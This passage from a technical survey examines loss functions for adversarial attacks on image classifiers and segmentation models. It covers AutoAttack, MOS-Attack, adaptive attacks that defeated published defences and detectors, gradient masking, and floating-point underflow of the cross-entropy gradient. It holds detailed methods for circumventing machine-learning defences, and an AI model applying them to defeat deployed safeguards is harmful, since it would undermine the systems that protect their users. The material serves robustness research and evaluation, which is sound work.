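One defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps as the pixels change, and the gradient gives little information about where the jumps lead. Its designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. APGD reduced this to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with targeted DLR, while FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.4%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice the queries and ten restarts,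 accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half of what the varied ensemble had left.

Carlini and colleagues recommend gradient-free attacks mainly as a diagnostic. With full access to the model, a gradient attack should almost always do better than a gradient-free one. If the gradient-free attack does better on more than a few images, that is strong evidence of gradient masking, in which gradients vanish or are misleading even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

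In Croce and Hein's results, the best attack varied between models. Targeted DLR was best on 33 of the 49 models, Square Attack on nine (eight of them digit networks) and FAB on five, with ties on the other two. Cross-entropy was never the sole best attack on these models, but it was the best in all nine tests of defences with random components. An image that barely crosses the boundary may fool such a defence on one attempt and not on the next, but cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the image has crossed.

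### How far the published figures fell

The 49 models came from recent conference papers on defences. For all but one, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The median drop was 3.9 points. Thirteen models dropped by more than 10 points, eight of them by more than 30. In the worst case, robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The exception was a model whose designers had already tested it with 180 restarts of 200 steps, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure. Robust accuracy also fell in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven of them.

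These drops came partly from the weakness of the original tests, and only partly from running several attacks. For 45 of the 49 models, targeted DLR alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. But relying on it alone would have put the defence with the jumping outputs at 32.3% instead of 18.5%.

### MOS-Attack: eight losses in one objective

Guo and colleagues combine the losses during the search instead of combining the results afterwards. Their MOS-Attack uses eight losses: cross-entropy, the margin, DLR, a variant of cross-entropy that also penalises how far the leading wrong class's probability is from 1, and four searched losses from Xia and colleagues. It alters several copies of the image at once. For each loss, it takes the highest value that any copy reaches, and it tries to raise the lowest of these eight values.

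Maxima and minima have kinks that disturb gradient steps, so the attack replaces them with smooth versions. If f(i, k) is the value of loss i on candidate k, it maximises

g = −μ × log{ sum over losses i of 1 / [sum over candidates k of exp(f(i, k) / μ)] }

where μ controls the smoothing. With two losses and one candidate, the inner sum has a single term and the formula becomes

g = −μ × log[exp(−f1/μ) + exp(−f2/μ)]

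which is a smooth minimum. If f1 is 1.0, f2 is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, g is 0.499, just below the smaller loss. The gradient of g is a weighted average of the two losses' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(−f1/μ) and exp(−f2/μ). Here the weights are 0.007 and 0.993, so nearly all the effort goes into the loss that lags behind. With a larger μ of 0.5, they are 0.27 and 0.73. Adding a second candidate lets each candidate specialise in one loss, because only the better value for each loss matters much.

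MOS-Attack is designed to make all eight losses high, whereas an ensemble needs only one attack to succeed. A positive margin is enough for an error, whatever the other losses are. The printed formula doesn't put the losses on a common scale. The searched loss that sums exp(10 × p(i) / p(top)) always exceeds 22,000, while DLR stays at or below zero until the attack succeeds. This searched loss would therefore have almost no effect on a smooth minimum, unless the code rescales it.

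Guo and colleagues tested MOS-Attack on 12 CIFAR-10 models. For comparison, they ran APGD separately on each loss with five restarts and kept the best of the 40 results for each image. This reference is only the best result they found, though they call it an upper bound. The gap between MOS-Attack and the reference was 0.27 to 0.76 points with one candidate and 50 steps, and 0.08 to 0.34 points with eight candidates.

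Most of that success seems to come from the choice of losses. On four models, Guo and colleagues also ran the attack with only three losses and one candidate. With three of the searched losses, the attack came within 0.3 points of the eight-loss version with five candidates. With cross-entropy, the margin and DLR, it did two to three points worse. That combination was also 0.2 to 0.3 points worse than APGD on cross-entropy alone, so combining objectives in one search can weaken the attack. Separate runs avoid this risk because any run's success counts even if the others fail.

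### Which losses overlap

Guo and colleagues also examined which losses each candidate did well on. They first discarded candidates that added little, then counted a candidate as doing well on a loss if it reached more than 75% of that loss's best rescaled value among all the candidates for the image. Of the remaining candidates, 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on ImageNet did well on all eight losses. The losses therefore mostly favor the same altered images. However, the threshold is fairly loose, and the count is based on how high the losses were, not on whether the model made an error.

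Among the other candidates, the two most common patterns divide the losses into a group of six and a group of two. Guo and colleagues do not explain the split, but their formulas suggest that it depends on the correct label, which all six losses in the larger group use and the other two do not. The two kinds of loss conflict mainly after the image has crossed the boundary. A loss that uses the label then keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in its error, while a loss without the label falls again. Some of the measured disagreement may therefore occur on images where the attack has already succeeded, and disagreement there does not affect robust accuracy.

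### What an extra attack finds

Xie and colleagues measured the remaining benefit by adding one more attack to PMA on ten CIFAR-10 models. Robust accuracy fell by 0.00 to 0.52 percentage points, depending on the model and the attack. The most effective addition was APGD on targeted DLR, which lowered accuracy by 0.15 points on average, or about 15 of 10,000 test images. Adding a cross-entropy attack never lowered it by more than 0.03 points, probably because PMA's first stage already follows the cross-entropy gradient. This agrees with Carlini and colleagues' warning that nearly identical attacks add little. Even with a series of 17 attacks, robust accuracy was less than one point below AutoAttack's result on every model.

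The benefit is also very uneven. The 0.52 points come from one model, whose accuracy fell by 0.3 points or more under each of several quite different attacks. No attack lowered any other model's accuracy by more than 0.23 points. Similarly, on 40 of the 49 models tested with AutoAttack, its four parts together lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points more than the best part alone. The difference exceeded one point on only five models. One was the defence with the jumping outputs, and the other four came from the methods that Ma and colleagues later linked to imbalanced gradients. An evaluator cannot know in advance whether a new defence belongs to this minority, or which part will work best on it. Extra objectives therefore mostly find adversarial examples for a few more images on ordinary adversarially trained models, and are mainly useful in case the preferred attack fails badly on a particular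 model.

The attacks in an ensemble should fail in different ways, so that one can succeed where another fails. AutoAttack's designers chose its attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automated this choice with a search. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that AutoAttack does not indicate how far its result is from the worst case. They start with a pool of attacks that look for the smallest successful change, and repeatedly add the run that most improves the result per forward or backward pass through the model. They score an ensemble by how closely it matches the best result of the whole pool across all budgets.

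On 13 models not used in the selection, the largest ensemble averaged a score of 99.6% under the infinity-norm, against 99.2% for AutoAttack, and 99.6% under the 2-norm, against 97.1%. The score somewhat favours the ensemble because its members come from the pool of attacks that defines 100%.

Scionis and colleagues' selection is also relevant to MultiTargeted. Under the infinity-norm, their ensemble used 8,700 of its 12,000 passes for random restarts and only 100 for targeted runs, while under the 2-norm it used 4,700 for targeted runs. Xie and colleagues, who worked with the infinity-norm, had found that a targeted attack was the most useful addition. The two results are compatible because PMA was a single untargeted run, whereas Scionis and colleagues' ensemble could use restarts to succeed on some of the same images.

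## The view that the loss must be written for the system under test

An ensemble such as AutoAttack uses objectives that its designers chose before they saw the model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue that no such choice can be enough, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. They call this an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem and do not prove it, but they give examples of defences that block standard attacks, some by design and others by accident.

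*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* proposed a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer in order to block gradient-based attacks. The paper claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for one version. Tramèr and colleagues kept cross-entropy as the loss but averaged its gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

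Another defence, which combines several networks, accidentally made its gradient numerically unstable through the logarithms and exponentials in its code. The original evaluation reported 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unstable operations and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. Attacking each wrong class in turn, with five restarts per class, brought it below 5%.

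On this view, an evaluator must find out how a particular system fails and write an objective for that system. The result is an adaptive attack, designed for one defence with full knowledge of how it works.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from a defence's own design. There were three causes, and each needed a different remedy:

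- Some defences contain a step that has no usable derivative. The attacker runs the real step on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass.
- Some change the image or the network at random. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some run a long loop of computation before classifying, so that the gradient vanishes or explodes. The attacker rewrites the image in terms of another variable, chosen so that the loop leaves the image unchanged and the gradient does not have to pass through it.

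Thermometer encoding is an example of the first kind. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The designers wrote their own attack for these codes and measured 50% accuracy, or 80% when they also trained the network on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth version of the encoding on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0% for the first network and 30% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

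Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the seven defences completely, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9% when the defence was used without additional adversarial training. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training, and they could not reduce the claimed robustness of either. Because the successful attacks mainly repaired the gradient and did not depend on a new loss, the study is better evidence for adapting the attack to the system than for writing a new loss each time.

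### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose thirteen recent defences, most of them published with an adaptive attack, and circumvented them all. In most cases, accuracy fell to the level of an undefended model or of the same model without the added defence.

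Changing the objective was important in about half of the cases. In their own summary of what each attack illustrates, seven of the thirteen involve adapting the objective or making it a better measure of success. They also switched to the margin loss for an eighth, the combination of networks described above. Familiar objectives defeated the other five defences once the attack covered the whole defence, ran for longer or used better gradients. For one of these five, tripling the step size reduced the reported accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of ten reduced it to 10%.

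#### A classifier that measures distances

One of the seven defences trains a network to turn an image x into a list of features g(x). Each class i has a fixed centre μ(i) in feature space, and the system assigns x to the class whose centre is nearest to g(x).

1. **The original objective.** The designers treated the negative distance to each centre as a logit, applied the softmax and ran standard attacks such as PGD on cross-entropy.
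2. **Why it failed.** The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, and with gaps that large the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.
3. **A partial repair.** Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%, so scale was not the whole problem.
4. **The replacement.** They dropped the softmax and minimised the squared distance from g(x) to μ(t), running the attack once for each wrong class t.
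5. **The result.** Accuracy fell below 0.5% with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

The new loss follows the system's decision rule. If g(x) gets close enough to μ(t), class t must be the nearest and the attack succeeds. But the experiment doesn't show that a new loss was necessary. The ordinary margin loss would compare the distances to two centres without a softmax, and Tramèr and colleagues leave it to the reader to test whether PGD on that loss would also succeed.

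#### A classifier with a detector for each class

In another defence, an ordinary classifier first predicts a class i. A separate detector for that class then gives the image a score h(i), and the system rejects the image if the score is too low. A successful attack must both make the classifier choose a wrong class and get a high score from the detector for that class.

1. **The original objective.** The designers' attack maximised the margin loss until the classifier was wrong, and then maximised the highest h(i) among all the wrong classes.
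2. **Why it failed.** Only the detector for the predicted class matters. If the classifier answers "dog" while the "truck" detector has the highest wrong-class score, the attack spends its budget raising the truck score, and the system can still reject the image.
3. **A rejected repair.** The attack could raise the score for whichever class the classifier currently predicts. Tramèr and colleagues decided against this because the prediction may change during the run, which would waste the earlier steps.
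4. **The replacement.** They fixed a wrong class t for the whole run. The attack first maximises z(t) minus the highest other logit until this lead reaches a small constant, and from then on it maximises h(t). They gave each wrong class 100 steps and kept the best result.
5. **The result.** With the threshold set so that the system rejects 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

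The designers also proposed a version that omits the ordinary classifier and predicts the class with the highest detector score. Their attack maximised the highest wrong-class score and ignored the correct class's score. It could therefore raise both scores without changing the prediction, for example from 5 to 15 for the correct class and from 3 to 13 for a wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues maximised the target class's lead over the other classes first and its score second, which lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

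Both new attacks search once per wrong class, so part of the improvement may come from the additional searches. The remaining accuracy seems harder to reduce, since doubling the steps and using ten restarts lowered it by only one more point.

### Advice on choosing an objective

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with plain gradient descent on one simple loss and adding to it only when the attack fails. The evaluator can usually find out why a simple attack failed, whereas a complicated one could have failed for many reasons. They also advise looking for the part of a defence that matters most. One classifier they studied added up four scores for each class, but only one differed much between classes. Attacking that score alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5%.

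They also ask for a consistent loss, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. An inconsistent loss has the first of the two gaps that Xia and colleagues describe, so the attack can fail even with a perfect optimiser.

Whether a loss is consistent depends on the system. Even the margin loss can be a bad objective when the system includes a detector. One detector in the study adds random noise to the image and checks how much the logits change. PGD produces adversarial images with unusually high confidence, while attacks that minimise the change to the image produce ones unusually close to the decision boundary. The detector can recognise both.

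Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image of another class and minimised the squared difference between its logits and those of the attacked image. This always fooled the classifier. The detector, whose designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%, caught only 10% or 17% of the images, depending on the version. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the objective over the random noise, the detector caught none.

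Inconsistent losses sometimes work. Another defence takes a majority vote of three networks, so an attacker needs to fool only two. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD on the cross-entropy of the three networks' averaged probabilities. They knew that this loss was inconsistent, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. In tests of language models, the loss that an attack optimises also differs from the tester's goal.

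### Weighted sums and the choice of lambda

When an attack has several goals, the obvious approach is to add up a loss for each. One of the thirteen defences shows how complicated this can become. It rejects an image if random noise changes the classifier's probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the predicted class. An adversarial image therefore has to be stable under noise but easy to move to another class. The designers tested the defence with the loss

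L = λL1 + L2 + L3 + L4

L1 is a cross-entropy term for fooling the classifier, and L2 measures the effect of noise. L3 and L4 concern how easily a single gradient step can change the prediction. The step is towards other classes in L3 and away from the current class in L4. The loss has only one adjustable weight, and L3 and L4 need approximate gradients. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the terms other than L1 would hardly affect the result, but they did not measure this.

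Choosing λ is hard even with two terms. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) consider the sum of a classifier loss and λ times a detector loss. If λ is too large, the attack keeps making the image look more normal to the detector while the classifier is still right. If λ is too small, the attack keeps increasing the classifier's error on an image that the detector will reject. They call this "perturbation waste" because it uses up the budget on a goal the attack has already met. The attacker doesn't know the right range for λ in advance, and a value that works at the start of a run may not work at the end.

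Tramèr and colleagues report that the cross-entropy gradient can be as small as 10⁻⁵ when the classifier is confident and as large as 1 near the boundary. If the detector's gradient stayed at 0.01, λ would have to rise from 0.001 at the start to 100 near the boundary to give the two terms equal influence. Carlini and Wagner's constant c caused a similar problem. PGD avoids it by projecting each step back into a fixed budget, but an attacker can't use simple projection to ensure that a neural detector accepts the input.

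Tramèr and colleagues avoided the sum. They made a high-confidence adversarial image, then used binary search along the straight line between it and the original to find a point that passed both of the defence's tests. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the defence detected none of the images.

Bryniarski and colleagues offer a more general method for attacking a classifier protected by a detector. At each step, the attack uses the classifier's gradient if the image is not yet in the target class, and the detector's gradient if it is. A second version also removes the part of the chosen gradient that lies along the other gradient, so that progress on one goal interferes less with the other. The method reduced the accuracy of classifiers protected by four published detectors to 0%, while the detectors did worse than random guessing. For one of these defences, whose designers had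 reported a 2% attack success rate, the new attack reached 100% with the same budget when the detector wrongly rejected 5% of normal images.

### When the model labels every pixel

The right loss also depends on the type of output. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or sky, to every pixel, so an attacker may need to change more than 100,000 predictions with one perturbation. Evaluators report pixel accuracy and mean intersection over union (mIoU). The mIoU is the overlap between the predicted and true regions for a class divided by the area of their union, averaged over all classes.

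The simplest loss is the average cross-entropy over all pixels. The cross-entropy gradient pushes down each pixel's correct logit with weight 1 − p(y). A correctly labelled pixel with p(y) = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, while a wrongly labelled pixel with p(y) = 0.05 gets 0.95, or 19 times as much. The attack therefore pushes mostly on pixels that are already wrong. This does no harm when each image has only one label, because there are no other labels to change.

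Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, give the two groups of pixels different weights:

loss = (1 − λ) × (cross-entropy of correct pixels) + λ × (cross-entropy of wrong pixels)

λ = (t − 1) / 2T

where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. In a 100-step attack, wrong pixels have no weight at step 1, a weight of 0.25 at step 51 and 0.495 at step 100. Gu and colleagues found that ignoring wrong pixels throughout works less well, because later steps can make them correct again. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) describes the schedule as eventually giving wrong pixels the higher weight, but under this formula their weight never reaches one half.

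Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, use three losses:

- Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label. Its gradient vanishes as p(y) approaches zero, so pixels that are already badly wrong lose their influence.
- Masked cross-entropy counts only pixels that are still correct.
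- Balanced masked cross-entropy also divides each pixel's loss by the number of training pixels in its class. This gives rare classes more weight and is aimed at mIoU, which counts all classes equally.

The SEA ensemble runs 300 steps on each loss and keeps the worst result for each image. For mIoU, which depends on all the images together, it uses an approximate search. On a robust model for the Pascal VOC dataset, with a perturbation budget of 12/255, SEA reduced pixel accuracy to 28.1% and mIoU to 5.5%, compared with 45.3% and 15.8% for SegPGD.

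Those figures mix the effect of the loss with that of the optimiser. Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with APGD, starting with a larger budget and shrinking it during the run. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) later ran every loss with this optimiser for 300 steps. The table compares pixel accuracy on the same model at 12/255. CosPGD, an earlier attack, gives more weight to pixels on which the model is confident.

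| Loss or attack | Croce and colleagues | Matyasko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy | not reported | 53.1% |
| CosPGD | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| SegPGD | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 36.9% | not reported |
| TsallisPGD | not reported | 30.7% |
| SEA, three runs | 28.1% | not reported |

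Under the same optimiser, masked cross-entropy's lead over SegPGD shrinks from 13.8 points to 4.4, and SegPGD overtakes the Jensen–Shannon loss. The choice of loss still makes a large difference, since every reweighted loss in the second column beats plain cross-entropy by at least 14 points. At a budget of 4/255, however, all six losses that Matyasko and colleagues compared finish within half a point of each other.

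TsallisPGD uses a loss with an adjustable parameter q:

L = [1 − p(y)^(1−q)] / (1 − q)

The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p(y)^(1−q). As q approaches 1, the loss becomes cross-entropy. At q = 0, it is 1 − p(y), and two pixels with p(y) of 0.95 and 0.05 have equal weights. At q = −2, the correctly classified pixel has 361 times the weight of the misclassified one. With a single label, this factor would not affect signed steps, but with many pixels it determines which ones the attack focuses on.

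No single value of q was best in every setting. On Pascal VOC, pixel accuracy was lowest with q = 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, q = 0 at 8/255 and q = −1 at 12/255. One possible reason is that a small budget cannot change the predictions for the most confident pixels, so attacking them is wasted effort. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that attacking pixels with a confidence of 1 has minimal effect.

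Matyasko and colleagues therefore raise q steadily from −2 to 1 during the run. This schedule gave the lowest pixel accuracy, or tied for it, in 16 of 21 settings and the lowest mIoU in 13. In the case shown in the table, combining separate runs with different fixed values of q was a stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 27.2% compared with 30.7% for the schedule, but it took more computation. Even a loss written for segmentation thus benefits from varying q, both within a run and across several runs.

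### Why standard losses persist

The main objection to writing a loss for each system is that it takes time and skill. The thirteen defences also support this objection, since most of their designers had tried an adaptive attack and many had chosen a poor one. Evaluators told to write a suitable loss may not find one, and designers have little incentive to keep looking for an attack that defeats their own defence. A standard attack at least provides a minimum test that doesn't depend on their effort. Tramèr and colleagues accept such attacks as a sanity check, but point out that AutoAttack only partly succeeded against two of the defences that they broke completely, and that it can't be applied directly to systems with detectors.

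The practical work can also be considerable. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers on defences with public code, but got the code to run for only 46. Most of the others failed after a few hours of work, often because of outdated software or missing instructions. The final version of this benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), tested whether AI agents could write the attacks. The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in their original research code. AI agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what they could do now.

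Results from attacks written for individual defences would be hard to compare even if writing the attacks took less work. If one defence keeps 40% accuracy under an attack written for it and another keeps 50% under a different attack, the second may be more robust, or its attacker may have chosen a worse loss. A leaderboard needs the same test for every model. Standard losses suit that purpose best when the models are similar, as with adversarially trained image classifiers, and least when a defence adds a detector, random components or an unusual way of computing its answer.

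## Why attacks that use cross-entropy fail

Researchers designed most of the losses described so far to replace cross-entropy, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. Robey and colleagues and Liu and colleagues argue that it is the wrong objective, so an attack can maximize it and still fail. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, argue that floating-point errors make its gradient inaccurate. If precision is the problem, attackers could compute cross-entropy more carefully instead of replacing it, as the first explanation would require.

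### What a cross-entropy value guarantees

Because cross-entropy depends only on p(y), it settles the prediction only above one limit and below another.

1. If the loss is above log K, p(y) is below 1/K. The K probabilities average 1/K, so at least one wrong class must be above 1/K, and the model is wrong.
2. If the loss is below log 2, p(y) is above one half. The wrong classes share less than half between them, so none can overtake the correct class, and the model is right.
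3. If the loss is between log 2 and log K, both outcomes are possible. When the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, each has less than 1/K and the model is right. When one of them takes it all, that class has more than one half and the model is wrong.

In the undecided range, a prediction can be right or wrong at the same loss. The upper end of this range is log K for K classes, which is 2.30 for ten classes, 4.61 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand. Robey and colleagues use the two ends of the range to show that a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong prediction. If a model gives the correct class a probability slightly above 1/K and every other class about 1/K, its prediction is right, but the loss is near log K. If it splits nearly all the probability between the correct class and a slightly more probable rival, its prediction is wrong, but the loss is only near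 log 2. An attacker who could reach both points and kept the one with the higher loss would therefore keep the one the model classifies correctly.

With two classes, log K equals log 2, so the undecided range disappears. Cross-entropy is above log 2, about 0.69, exactly when the model is wrong. If attacks fail only because raising cross-entropy is not the same goal as causing a misclassification, cross-entropy should work as well as the margin loss on two-class models.

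### High-loss inputs that do not fool the model

Liu and colleagues found a real case of this on CIFAR-10. They altered the same image in two ways, both within a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Altered image | Correct class | Leading wrong class | Other eight classes | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30.25% | 20.24% | 49.5% | 1.196 | right |
| Second | 34.74% | 57.45% | 7.8% | 1.057 | wrong |

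Both losses are in the undecided range. The first image has the higher loss because its correct class has lost more probability, but that probability is spread over the nine other classes, and none of them is more probable than the correct class.

To see how common such cases are, they attacked six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks and published counts for three. On a ResNet-18, PGD on cross-entropy failed on 190 images where the attack they label C&W (probably PGD on the margin loss) succeeded. On those images, cross-entropy was on average 0.105 higher where PGD ended than where C&W ended. PGD had therefore succeeded in raising its loss, which would have stayed near its starting value if the gradient had vanished. This is good evidence for the wrong-goal explanation, although an average could hide some images on which PGD got stuck at a low loss.

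SDM, the staged attack from the same paper, missed 20 of the 190. Across the three networks and three reference attacks, it missed between 7% and 12% of the images selected in this way. However, the selection favours SDM. It includes only images on which PGD failed, so PGD's failure rate is 100% by construction, and it leaves out images on which PGD succeeded and C&W failed.

In a separate test on a ResNet-34, both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the images, PGD alone on another 1.84%, and C&W alone on 1.57%. Each attack missed some images that the other fooled, and PGD, which used cross-entropy, did slightly better overall. Since the margin loss has the right goal, C&W's misses must come from the search. Choosing the right goal removes one reason for failure but can make the search harder.

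How C&W compares with PGD also depends on the training method. The ResNet-34 above had standard adversarial training. On ResNet-34s trained with MART, HAT or LOAT, C&W's success rate was 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points higher than PGD's.

In Xie and colleagues' tests, the margin's average lead over cross-entropy was largest with a hundred classes and smallest with a thousand. The lead therefore didn't grow steadily with the number of classes, even though the undecided range widens as classes are added. This is a weak test because the models and the ImageNet budget differ, but a wide undecided range does harm only if the attack ends up inside it with several rivals close together.

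Robey and colleagues tested their remedy, an attack called BETA that works like MultiTargeted. With 30 steps per class, it came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine CIFAR-10 models. But APGD on targeted DLR, also with 30 steps, matched BETA on one model and did slightly better on the other eight. Searching once per class may explain both results, so they provide little evidence that cross-entropy's goal is what makes attacks fail.

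### How the gradient underflows to zero

The second explanation is underflow, in which a computer rounds a result to zero because it is far below the smallest positive number the format can store. If the correct class leads by a gap of Δ, the probability of the leading wrong class, and therefore its weight in the cross-entropy gradient, is at most e^(−Δ). When the gap is large enough, the weights of all the wrong classes underflow to zero. By then, the weight of the correct class, 1 − p(y), is also zero.

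Yu and Xu give the gap at which this happens for three common formats.

| Format | Smallest positive number | Gap at which e^(−Δ) reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.6 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 103.3 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 744.4 |

When the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is zero, its sign is also zero, so PGD doesn't change the image. If this happens for every image the model classifies correctly, the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy, even if small perturbations could easily fool the model.

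Judging from the formula, part of the gradient disappears much earlier. In single precision, p(y) rounds to 1 once the gap passes about 17. From there until the gap reaches about 103, the computed gradient still raises the wrong logits but no longer has the term that lowers the correct one. This resembles the imbalance that Ma and colleagues describe, but it comes from rounding.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma et al., 2025) works through one underflow by hand, for a network that classifies whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8. The wrong class should have had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computed value was zero, and so was the gradient. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the gradient was not zero. The gap of 97.8 is slightly below the single-precision limit in the table,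 but that limit relies on a special form, with fewer digits, for numbers smaller than about 10⁻³⁸. If a system sets those numbers to zero instead, the limit drops to a gap of about 87, which would explain the failure.

An older experiment shows the effect of precision more directly. A 2017 paper reported that networks resisted attack when trained so that their units were almost fully on or off. Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, rebuilt such networks and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. In one network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and accuracy under attack was 96.6%. They then computed the gradient on a copy with less steep units and tested the original network on the resulting images. Its accuracy fell to 1.7%. For a second network, scaling down the output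 layer reduced accuracy under attack from 98.0% to 8.4%. When they varied the steepness, the attack's success rate closely followed the share of non-zero gradient entries.

The remedy depends on where the saturation occurs. In the first network, the hidden layers had saturated, and changing the loss cannot restore a gradient that vanishes in earlier layers. In the second, the softmax at the output had saturated, so the margin loss, which skips the softmax, would probably have worked too. Defensive distillation also saturates the softmax. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* reported in 2016 that dividing the logits by the training temperature restored the gradients.

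### A test with only two classes

The ballot models are close to a controlled experiment because they have only two classes. In exact arithmetic, the gradients of the two losses differ only by the positive factor 1 − p(y), so both losses give the same signed steps. Both losses also have the same goal, and only one wrong class can receive weight. Any large difference between them must therefore come from numerical precision. Small differences could also arise because APGD, the optimiser in these tests, adjusts its step size according to the value of the loss.

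Mahmood and colleagues attacked six kinds of model, each trained on two datasets, at six budgets. Their second loss, which they call a modified DLR, is the margin loss. The table shows robust accuracy for five models trained on the harder dataset, which includes ambiguous marks. Each cell gives the cross-entropy result first, then the margin result.

| Model | 8/255 | 32/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
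| Linear classifier | 50.0% / 50.0% | 49.9% / 49.9% | 0% / 0% |
| CaiT, a transformer | 100% / 100% | 49.9% / 49.9% | 0% / 0% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 82.5% / 82.4% | 49.8% / 0% | 50.0% / 0% |
| VGG-16, a convolutional network | 100% / 100% | 2.0% / 2.3% | 45.3% / 0% |
| ResNet-20, a convolutional network | 30.4% / 0% | 64.7% / 0% | 64.4% / 0% |

Attacks with cross-entropy and with the margin loss left accuracy within half a point of each other in 55 of the 72 comparisons. In 16 of the other 17, the margin loss left accuracy 8 to 100 points lower, and 15 of these 16 involved the convolutional networks. A separate check of the first attack step fits this pattern. For the ResNet-20 trained on the easier dataset, the gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 clear images tested, while for the linear classifier it was never zero.

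None of these networks had a defence. They were confident because of ordinary training on an easy task, so an evaluator can run into underflow even when the designer did not try to hide the gradient. If the wrong-goal explanation is right, cross-entropy and the margin should agree when there are only two classes. In these results they did, except where the gradient had probably vanished.

### MIFPE: rescaling the logits by their gap

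Yu and Xu believe that precision matters well below the underflow point. Their loss, MIFPE (short for minimising the impact of floating-point errors), is cross-entropy computed on rescaled logits:

MIFPE = CE(T × z / Δ), with T = 1

Here Δ is the gap between the two highest logits at the current step. The attack treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After rescaling, the gap is always 1, so the second-placed class always has e^(−1), or 37%, of the top class's probability. For example, logits of 200, 150 and 80 and logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8 both become 4, 3 and 1.6. Like DLR, MIFPE does not depend on the scale of the logits, but MIFPE gives every class some weight.

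In their tests, each loss was run for 100 PGD steps with the same momentum and step-size schedule. MIFPE lowered accuracy more than cross-entropy, the margin or DLR did on all 19 CIFAR-10 models under the infinity-norm. The remaining accuracy was on average 0.23 points above the lowest published figures, which came from ensembles with at least 4,900 steps. MIFPE did less well on digit networks, where accuracy was up to 3.8 points above the lowest figure. The next table covers the three CIFAR-10 models for which they also plotted the gaps.

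| Defence | Gap between top two logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | MIFPE | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersphere embedding | below 1 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | below 10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Neural level sets | mostly in the thousands | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.06% | 39.77% |

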